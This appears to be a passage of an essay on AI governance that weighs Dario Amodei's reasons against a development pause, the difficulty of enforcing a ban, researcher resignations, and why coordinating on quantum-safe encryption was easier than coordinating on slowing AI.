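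Amodei rejects a pause for three reasons: authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. Thezvi objects that Amodei asserts the last reason without explaining it, and wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every country joined. His answer would show how much of his opposition is about China.

A ban has to solve the same problems as pacing. Inspectors would need access to the same companies, and a country that refused to join could gain even more. Legislators would also have to define superintelligence by something regulators could measure before a developer had built it. But inspectors may find it easier to enforce a ban on training runs above a certain size than to judge whether a company has moved too fast.

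Skilled researchers are hard to replace, so their resignations put pressure on companies even if Congress does nothing. Amodei has said that job candidates already influence rival companies when they explain why they chose Anthropic. But if everyone who worried about safety left, the companies would lose the people most likely to organise another open letter, report a dangerous shortcut or support a delay. Leaving makes most sense for someone whose warnings have no effect or whose work mainly makes models more powerful.

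### Why encryption was easier

Governments didn't need a treaty to start replacing encryption, because a ministry that switches early is safer even if China never switches. But a country that slows its AI development alone may be less safe if its rivals continue, so it has a reason to wait for them to slow down first.

Commercial incentives also favor preparing for quantum computers but discourage slowing down AI. Security companies earn money when customers switch to new encryption, while an AI company that delays a model loses sales.

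Cheating also matters much less with encryption than with AI. A bank that falsely claims to have changed its encryption mostly endangers itself and its customers, and anyone can test its public website. But if an AI company only pretends to slow down, it gains ground on every company that kept its promise.

Under the agreements rivals reached in 2026, each loses little if another breaks its word. The White House accord set no limit on the pace of development, and the American and Chinese governments can both use an incident channel without giving up any chips.
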